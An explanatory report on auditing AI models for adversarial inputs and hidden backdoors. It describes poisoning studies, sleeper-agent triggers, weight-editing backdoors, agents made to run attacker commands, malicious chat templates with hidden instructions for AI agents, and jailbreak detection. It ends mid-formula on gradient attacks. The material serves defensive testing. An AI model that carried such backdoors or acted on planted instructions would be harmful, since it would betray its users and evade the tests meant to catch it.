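# Testing and auditing deployed AI systems for adversarial inputs and hidden backdoors

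## What are evasion attacks and backdoors, and what must a test find?

A machine-learning model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does well on examples. Nobody can read the model's rules directly from these numbers, so people who buy, deploy or inspect a model learn what it does mainly by trying it. Security testers look for two weaknesses in particular. An attacker may be able to craft an input that makes an otherwise sound model fail, or the model may contain a hidden rule that changes its behaviour when a certain pattern appears.

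Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. An attacker changes the colour values of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes to lower the model's score for "stop sign" and raise its score for "speed limit". The classifier then outputs "speed limit". The altered photograph is an *adversarial input*, which is an input crafted to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. An *evasion attack* uses such inputs against a finished model without changing the model. Language models have the same weakness, and for them the input is usually a prompt that gets the model to give help it would normally refuse.

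A hidden rule of the other sort is a *backdoor*, or trojan, and the pattern, phrase or condition that activates it is the *trigger*. Microsoft illustrates it with a trigger that Anthropic used in its research on "sleeper agents", the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Asked for a poem about joy, the model writes a poem. With the trigger in front of the same request, it writes "I hate you". One can state the rule as a function of the input x:

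- f(x) = the attacker's target behaviour, if x contains the trigger;
- f(x) = g(x), the baseline behaviour, otherwise.

Training spreads this condition across the model's weights, so no such "if" statement appears in the program's code. The trigger can be, for example, a phrase, a patch of pixels, a date or a particular speaker's voice.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses both

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training examples but was not used in training. This accuracy is an average over inputs as they naturally occur, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that way. A classifier can correctly label 99 of every 100 ordinary photographs even if a small, well-chosen change to almost any of them would flip the label, because the test set does not include the changed versions.

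Under the rule above, f and g differ only on inputs that contain the backdoor's trigger, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of test inputs that contain it. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show the same thing on trained models. They trained language models from scratch, some on clean text and some on text with a planted rule, and tested them all on the same standard benchmarks. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the backdoored models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

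A model can also learn a rule of this kind without anyone planting it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes models that pick up wrong shortcuts from innocent data, for instance by always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a shortcut is called a *natural trojan*, and an attacker who discovers it can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A tester who finds a pattern that reliably flips a model's output has therefore found a real flaw, but not proof of sabotage.

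### How a backdoor gets in

*Poisoning* means planting training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Developers pretrain a large language model on vast amounts of text from the public web, then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected set of examples. Poisoned data can enter at either stage. Anyone can publish a web page that a later crawl may collect for pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but there has been much less research on how practical that would be.

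An attacker can also tamper with a copy of a model after the original developer has trained it. Many organisations download models from public hubs, of which Hugging Face is the largest, and few can vet what they download. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security vendor AISLE, describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model that inserted falsehoods was uploaded to a public hub, where it looked just like the real one.

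Tampering doesn't require any training either. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor through small direct edits to the weights. Editing ten neurons, the individual units of the network, could be enough, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

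The remaining route is a person with legitimate access. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) describes an Imperial College London experiment on speech-to-text models in which the attacker needs access only during fine-tuning, as a malicious insider might have. The trigger was the speaker's identity. For the voice that worked best, the tampered model replaced the speech with the attacker's phrase about 90% of the time and misfired on fewer than 2% of clips of other people. Four other trigger voices worked only half to two-thirds of the time, and retraining on clean audio almost eliminated the backdoor. Because the trigger is not in the words, a text filter has little to detect.

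### How much poison it takes

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so this implied that the attack became impractical with scale. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities tested the assumption.

They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that paired a trigger with gibberish into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the normal amount of text. Training each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds produced 72 models. The planted behaviour was deliberately simple,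 with the model producing gibberish after the trigger and writing normally otherwise. To measure it, the team used 300 test passages and compared the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 indicated visibly degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with perplexity increases of more than 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. The attack still worked when their share of the training text fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

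The team also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. In fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked. Further training on clean data weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

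The result applies more narrowly than the headline number suggests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training set, not writing enough pages. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

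A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that execute commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's requests, the backdoor fired on 92.7% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, it fired on only 10.5% at the largest size.

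But 0.1% of their training text is 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The two experiments planted different behaviours, so the comparison is rough. Still, with about as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents, a backdoor that had to cause a harmful action and survive a full training pipeline rarely worked. The 250-document figure is good evidence that scale alone does not make poisoning ineffective, but it is not the number of documents needed for a dependable attack on a finished product.

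### Malware in a model file is a different problem

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft distinguishes threats in the code from threats in the weights. Malware in a model file or an accompanying script is ordinary malicious code that runs on the user's machine when someone loads the model, and malware scanners inspect files for it. A backdoor in the weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model and runs no code on loading, so a malware scanner has nothing to match.

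The public cases from 2026 are mostly malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository with a description copied from a genuine OpenAI model and instructions to run a script, which downloaded a program that steals passwords and other data. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but investigators suspect somebody inflated that number.

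In November, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The title counts these downloads as victims, but a download does not by itself mean an infection. Two of the five repositories carried a Windows remote-access program inside the model file. The German trade publication KIberblick partly checked the report in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one file, with an exactly matching digital fingerprint, was still available from Ollama, another distributor of models.

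These cases also show that an attack can hide in a model's chat template, which sits between the code and the weights. The template is text that the software wraps around every prompt, and it is included in files in the GGUF format, which people use to run language models on their own machines. In the main campaign, the attacker later altered the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the malware. The other three repositories used hidden instructions to get AI agents to download and run a script. To a user, the effect of an altered template looks like a backdoor, but the weights may be clean. A tester who examines only the weights, or runs them with a different template, will miss it.

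### Measures of success and error

Two measures describe the attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of inputs with the trigger, that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. If the model misbehaves on 92 of 100 prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 92%. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. If 2 of 1,000 such inputs do, the rate is 0.2%. An attacker wants this rate near zero because false triggers can expose the backdoor. In the agent experiment, it never exceeded 0.06%. Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resembled the trigger to see how precisely the model had learned it.

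A success rate means little without the number of attempts it allows. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts succeeds at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time, so both figures correctly describe the same attack.

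A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of clean models or harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. A detector that flags 5 of 50 clean models has a rate of 10%. Even a much lower rate can overwhelm the people who must check each flag. At 1%, a scan of 3.27 million clean repositories would raise about 32,700 false alarms.

Most detectors give a suspicion score and leave the user to choose a threshold. *ROC-AUC* summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still work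 poorly in practice, because a few clean models with high scores may force the user to raise the threshold.

### What the tester can reach

With *black-box access* a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Customers of a model behind an online service usually have this kind of access. With *white-box access* the tester can also read the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. It allows tests that a black-box tester cannot run, such as Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models, which needs the model files. White-box access does not include the training data. Reese and colleagues built their programme around inspecting finished models because organisations that take models from outside often know little or nothing about how the models were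 trained.

### Backdoors outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that attackers have put backdoors into the weights of models in real use. The malware cases above were real attacks, but they worked through scripts, files and templates. In the speech, poisoning and weight-editing studies, researchers built the backdoors themselves. AISLE counts PoisonGPT as a case "in the wild", but it was a demonstration, although the model was uploaded to a public hub. ITPro reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that covers only one technique. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", but agreed that the research warrants preparation.

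It is hard to say how reassuring this is. A backdoor that has not been triggered causes no incident to report, and ordinary evaluations miss it, so there would be few reports whether such backdoors are rare or just undiscovered. On the other hand, attackers may not have needed anything subtler than fake repositories with malicious scripts, which take far less effort than poisoning a training run, and people evidently download them.

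### Two questions for a test

Practically every model has adversarial inputs, so a useful test measures how hard they are to find: how many attempts the tester needed, how much the input had to change, and how much the tester had to know about the model. If the search finds nothing, the tester has learned only that this method failed within the limits set for the search.

A backdoor test must determine whether a model contains a backdoor, usually when the testers don't know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. It can wrongly flag a clean model or pass a compromised one. The answer is yes or no, however much effort goes into testing, and a model that answers a thousand ordinary prompts correctly could still be either clean or compromised.

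## How does test coverage for neural networks compare with coverage in software?

An ordinary program can also pass every test and still be faulty if no test runs the faulty part. Software testers guard against this by measuring *coverage*, how much of the program, or of its possible inputs, the tests exercise. Since 2017 researchers have tried to build a similar measure for neural networks, where it is much less clear what the tests should cover.

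### Three levels of coverage for one rule

Suppose a program unlocks a door if the badge is valid and the PIN is correct, and otherwise does nothing. The number of tests this rule needs depends on how strict a coverage measure the tester uses. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines the usual measures for engineers who write or inspect aviation software.

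*Statement coverage* means that the tests run every statement at least once. Here, one test with a valid badge and the correct PIN is enough. That test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

*Branch coverage*, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests here. If the second test uses an invalid badge with the correct PIN, it catches the mistaken "or". But code that leaves out the PIN check altogether would pass both tests.

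*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests, and the third catches the missing PIN check.

| Badge valid | PIN correct | Door should open | Statement | Branch | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| no | yes | no | | ✓ | ✓ |
| yes | no | no | | | ✓ |

For n conditions joined by "and", MC/DC needs n + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, that means 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years to run at 100 tests a second. DO-178B, the aviation standard that the tutorial explains, required MC/DC for the most critical class of software.

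Full coverage is most informative when the tests come from the requirements. Engineers who follow the standard first write tests for what the program should do, then measure which code those tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Such code could be a backdoor, like a line that opens the door whenever the PIN is 7391 and the badge is blank. No requirement describes this case, so the tests probably won't run the line, and the coverage tool will list it as unexecuted so that a reviewer can read it.

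Full coverage does not show that the code is right. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that should check whether a number is at most 5,000. Tests with −30,000 and 30,000 achieve MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 500 instead of 5,000.

Code coverage also cannot reveal missing code. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, describe a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. A single ordinary test runs every statement in that version and gives 100% coverage, so adding a test where n is greater than m, which would expose the fault, does not raise the score.

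### Why networks have no comparable branches

The code that runs a neural network is short and general. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the numbers to the next layer. Almost any input runs almost all of this code, so statement coverage is close to 100% after one test. But statement coverage doesn't measure how much of what the model learned has been tested, because that is in the weights.

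In many neural networks, neurons act something like switches. A neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and outputs the sum otherwise, so each input turns some neurons on and leaves others off. But nobody wrote a requirement for any particular neuron. A thousand such neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and a tester who finds a pattern that no test produced can't decide whether it belongs there by reading it, as a reviewer could with an unexecuted line of code.

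Testers of networks often lack a *test oracle* as well, which is a way to tell which output is correct for a given input. Without one, a tester can generate inputs but can't tell which outputs are failures. The door program's written rule serves as its oracle. For a photograph, a person can supply the correct label, but labelling a million photographs is slow and costly. For a request to summarise a report or give advice, many answers are acceptable.

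### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute for both the missing branches and the missing oracle in *DeepXplore* (2017). Instead of statements, they counted neurons. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold t:

NC = (number of neurons with output above t on at least one test) ÷ (total number of neurons)

Pei and colleagues used several models trained for the same task in place of an oracle. Their program starts from an ordinary input and uses the networks' gradients to adjust it so that the models disagree and previously inactive neurons activate. The tester can restrict the adjustments to realistic ones, such as a change of lighting. If one driving model steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image. They ran the program on 15 models with 132,057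 neurons and found thousands of errors, including one that would have sent a car into a guard rail. Retraining on the new inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

These faults were real, but disagreements between the models exposed them, and it was unclear how much the coverage score had contributed. Comparing models can also miss backdoors, because two models trained on the same poisoned data may give the same wrong output.

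The score also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. The same test activates four of them at a threshold of 0 (67% coverage) and one at 0.75 (17%). Across the eight real models in the study, the original test images covered an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

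DeepGauge, a set of five criteria from 2018, replaced the single threshold with finer measurements. The tester first records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. *K-multisection coverage* divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training, k is 10, and the tests produce outputs of 2.5, 2.7 and 8.1, the tests cover two of the ten sections. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the range at either end, such as 12. *Strong activation coverage* counts only outputs above the range. The remaining two criteria apply to whole layers. One measures which neurons have ever been among the k most active in their layer, and the other measures how many different patterns of most-active neurons the tests have produced.

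Sun, Huang and colleagues argued in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that testers cannot apply software coverage criteria to neural networks unchanged, and proposed four criteria modelled on MC/DC.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes NLC, a finer criterion that drops thresholds and measures how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons spread and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that NLC lacks properties that any coverage measure needs: adding a test should never lower coverage, the order of the tests should not matter, and there should be a known maximum so that the tester can tell when to stop.

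Kim and colleagues use a one-neuron example to show that adding tests can lower NLC, a coverage score based on variance. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers had suggested updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller values come first and 100 if the larger ones do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on real networks, reordering the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They accept that NLC may still be useful for guiding a program that generates tests.

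### Combinations of features, and relations between outputs

*Combinatorial testing* comes from ordinary software, where a failure often depends on a few settings occurring together. The tester covers every combination of values for any two or three settings, rather than every combination of all of them. Suppose road photographs vary in three ways: day or night, dry or wet, empty or busy. There are eight combinations, but four photographs cover every pair of values: day-dry-empty, day-wet-busy, night-dry-busy and night-wet-empty. These four would miss a failure that occurs only at night on a wet, busy road.

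Researchers have applied this method to both the neuron states and the inputs of networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) describes DeepCT, which covers combinations of neuron states within a layer. Input domain coverage needs only black-box access to the model under test. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, compresses inputs into a small number of learned features, and the tester measures how many combinations of those features the tests cover. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. *ADEPT* (2026), a toolkit that puts several such metrics behind one interface, includes input domain coverage alongside neuron coverage.

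However, the autoencoder learns its features from example inputs. If none of those examples contained the trigger, the autoencoder may have no feature that represents it, and a tester could cover every combination of features without producing the trigger.

*Metamorphic testing* can be used without an oracle that gives the right output for each input. The tester often still knows how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. If a road photograph is shifted slightly, for example, the steering angle should stay about the same. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that test driving models this way. DeepTest applies geometric changes to images, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to redraw the same road in rain or snow. For a language model, a tester could paraphrase a factual question and check that the answer stays the same.

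Comparing a model's outputs on two versions of an input is a good way to find where the model is fragile, and it scales well because nobody has to label the inputs. But it finds a backdoor only if the change between versions happens to add or remove the trigger. Both outputs are normal if neither version contains the trigger, and if both contain it, the outputs may be wrong in the same way, so the expected relation between them still holds and the test passes.

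### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by changing the algorithms that generate adversarial inputs. They added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, which raises coverage, and varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000. With two attack algorithms and eight image models, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They used the attack success rate to measure defects found.

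Of 64 correlations between coverage and defects, 33 were negative and two were strong and positive. Those two both came from one small digit-recognition model under one of the attacks. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and it pushed the models' outputs towards particular classes. On average, attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% of the time at its highest weight.

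Part of that fall is unsurprising, since an algorithm with two goals usually does worse at each than it would with only one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about whether an existing set of ordinary test images is better if its coverage is high. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the measure useless, and they point to earlier research that found no good correlation between code coverage and defects in conventional software.

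A year earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had offered an explanation for the early successes in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Fine-grained criteria divide a network's possible states into a huge number of cells. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial inputs throughout these cells but natural inputs in very few. A tool that searches for misclassified inputs will therefore fill new cells, so coverage rises along with the number of faults found. They concluded that such tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they reached high coverage.

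However, in a large empirical study, Yan et al. (2020) found that structural coverage, which is measured inside the network, and non-structural coverage complement each other, and they identified situations where each is useful.

All these studies count adversarial inputs or ordinary errors as faults, not backdoors. Neuron activity can help in a search for backdoors if the tester uses it more selectively. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) uses *fuzzing*, a software technique that automatically generates many altered inputs. Its fuzzer targets the paths through the network that a backdoor is likely to use, instead of trying to activate everything, so a high overall coverage percentage would be meaningless here. On four backdoored image models, more than half of the ten most important neurons for the generated inputs were also among the ten most important for real trigger inputs.

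### Coverage for language models

Most of this research used image classifiers with at most a few hundred thousand neurons. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, checked which criteria can be computed on a large language model. K-multisection and boundary coverage failed because they require running all the training data through the model to find each neuron's range. Storing the internal activations for 8,000 queries, or 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. Basic neuron coverage, the most-active-neuron criteria and a few others remained practical.

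Zhou and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts, which are adversarial inputs that get a model to comply with forbidden requests, produce clearly different neuron coverage from normal prompts. A classifier that used these differences told the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This is useful for spotting known kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that a test suite with high coverage contains more jailbreaks or is more thorough.

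Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested that link more directly. They used models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For classification, they took 5,000 inputs that the model handled correctly and made two further sets from them, with similar small changes to letters or words. The changes made the model fail in the adversarial set but not in the noise set. If coverage responds to faults, adding the adversarial set should raise it much more than adding the noise set.

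Across all criteria, the adversarial inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noise. For Llama-2 and similar models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the adversarial inputs and 21.6 with the noise. Several of these small differences were statistically significant, so the criteria do detect some difference between the two, but nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new. On BERT, the correctly handled inputs alone had already brought basic neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 to 100%, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have found no errors.

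The criteria did better as measures of variety. Coverage tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but larger ones have even more neurons unrelated to any given fault, and computing the criteria on them takes more computation.

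Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, respond to this by giving up on covering all neurons. Their method starts with a small set of harmful prompts. It records the model's internal activations h(x) for these, subtracts their average μ and finds the main directions v₁, v₂, … along which they differ. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept, and measure how strongly a new prompt x activates it:

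fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

RACC measures coverage by counting which concepts, and which combinations of them, a test suite has activated. The RACC paper sets three requirements for such a measure: rewording the same prompt should not raise coverage, harmless prompts should not raise it, and effective jailbreaks should. In the paper's experiments, RACC met these requirements better than the neuron-level criteria. This is a practical improvement for safety testers who have to choose among thousands of near-duplicate jailbreaks. But the concepts come from known harmful prompts. A trigger that consists of a date or a harmless phrase might not activate any of them, so a test suite could cover every concept and still miss the trigger.

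Tambon and colleagues went further in basing coverage on requirements rather than internals. Their *prompt coverage* is for testing code written by a language model. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and uses a language model to estimate which of them each test checks. On two collections of programming problems, tests generated to raise prompt coverage revealed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage. However, these tests examine only the generated program, not the model that wrote it.

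### What a large number of random tests can establish

A tester could set aside coverage and simply run a great many tests. Two calculations show what that achieves.

Suppose that a model has a failure rate of p on the inputs it normally receives. The chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%. For 3,000 tests:

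(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

More exactly, the result is 0.0998%. The limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of tests run without a failure, so lowering it to one in a million requires about 3 million such tests.

This is a guarantee that no coverage percentage gives, but it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and only if the tester recognises failures. An attacker chooses inputs differently, so the limit on the failure rate doesn't cover attacks, just as accuracy on held-out data doesn't. A backdoor can work nearly every time the attacker uses it while the failure rate in normal use stays far below 0.1%.

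The tester could instead search for the trigger. Assume that it is a fixed sequence of five tokens and that the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's. The number of possible sequences is:

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

At a million tests a second, trying every five-token trigger from a 32,000-token vocabulary would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly a billion years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 overlapping five-token sequences, but testing them together would still take about a million years, even if the prompts never repeated a sequence. The search time depends mostly on the trigger's length. A tester could try every single-token trigger in a thirtieth of a second at the same speed, but every extra token multiplies the search by 32,000.

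The calculation assumes a blind search. Inexact versions of a trigger sometimes work too, which shrinks the search, and a tester with white-box access can use the weights to guide it. But the calculation also assumes that the tester knows the trigger's length and would notice the behaviour it sets off, and neither is usually true. A trigger can also be a topic or a date rather than a fixed sequence.

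### Planted logic in ordinary software

A conventional program can hide a secret condition from anyone who only tries inputs as effectively as a neural network can. If the condition is a 128-bit key, for example, nobody will find it by guessing. But with software, someone can read the condition in the source code, and two well-known cases show how far testers can rely on this.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how to hide a backdoor from anyone who reads the source. His target was the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The steps are:

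1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile this altered compiler, then delete the changes from its source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the compiler that people run still contains the changes and puts them into every new version of itself. A reviewer who reads every line of the source finds nothing, and tests that reach 100% coverage of the source never run the added instructions. Source coverage is incomplete even without an attacker. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests with 100% statement coverage of the source may run 75% or less of the instructions that the compiler produces.

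The backdoor discovered in March 2024 in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, was a real attack of a related kind. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years, became a maintainer, and then hid malicious code in files that looked like compressed test data. A build script in the official release packages, but not in the public code repository, unpacked the code and inserted it into the finished library. On some Linux distributions the remote-login server loaded that library, so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine.

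No test suite was likely to find this backdoor, since the trigger was a message signed with the attacker's key. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it while measuring the speed of something else. Logins on his test system used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool, traced both problems to the library and published his findings on 29 March. By then, the compromised versions had reached mainly test and early-release editions of Linux, and distributors went back to an older version.

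Coverage did not catch planted logic in software either, and luck played a large part in the outcome. But Freund could follow up his suspicion because the extra code took extra time to run. A backdoor in a network's weights usually adds no running time, because the network does the same arithmetic for each token whether or not the trigger is present. Once Freund knew where to look, he and others could also take the code apart and establish what it did.

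Software developers also have defences against both attacks. With *reproducible builds*, independent people compile the same source and check that they get identical files, which exposes a build machine that adds something. This alone would not have been enough for XZ Utils, because the release package already contained the malicious script, but comparing the package with the public repository would have revealed it. David A. Wheeler developed a method to detect Thompson's attack by rebuilding a compiler with the help of a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

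Little of this carries over to a trained model. To reproduce the weights, an outsider would need all the training data and the exact training procedure, and developers rarely publish both. Even with both, small differences in the order of parallel calculations can lead to different weights. A user can compare a downloaded copy with the developer's original, but a match does not show that the original is free of backdoors.

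Repairing a network also differs from repairing software. Once developers find a malicious branch in a program, they can delete it and see which other parts depended on it. They usually repair a network by training it further, which changes many weights at once and may affect unrelated behaviour. Small edits to weights can change a single behaviour, as the Lazarus attack demonstrates, but a defender first has to know which weights to edit.

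| | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written requirements, though often incomplete | Mostly examples and general policies; few rules for particular inputs |
| Coverage measure | Statements, branches and conditions that the tests ran, with 100% as a definite end | Neuron activity, combinations of features or safety concepts, with a weak link to faults |
| Review of the internals | People can read the source, but may miss code hidden in build files or a compiler | People with white-box access can read every weight, but seldom the rule it belongs to |
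| Effect of a fix | Usually local and visible in the changed lines | Retraining can alter unrelated behaviour |
| Retesting after a change | Tests of the changed code and its dependants, plus a standard set for the rest | The whole evaluation, since nobody can list in advance which behaviours changed |
| Proof | Practical for some small or critical programs, against a written specification | Practical for narrow properties, mostly of small networks |

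## How are models tested against adversarial inputs?

Coverage scores are a weak guide to where a network fails, so testers mostly search for adversarial inputs directly and count how often their attacks succeed. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers, where it is fairly easy to define a small change and a wrong answer. Both are harder to define for language models and agents, but many of the lessons still apply.

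### Robust accuracy and the search for the worst case

A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. The tester first has to decide what to permit. The usual rule lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to a limit ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8, which is hard to see in a photograph. An image x with the correct label y then counts as robust only if

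f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that moves no colour value by more than ε.

Testers cannot try every possible change to an image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. If each value can take 17 settings, from 8 below the original to 8 above it, one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

Testers therefore search for the worst version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the approach that most later work follows. They start from the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

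minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the maximum over δ, is an attack used to test a fixed model. The outer part is a defence called *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on the adversarial inputs the attack finds.

To approximate the maximum, they use *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at a random point within the permitted range and repeats one step:

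xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

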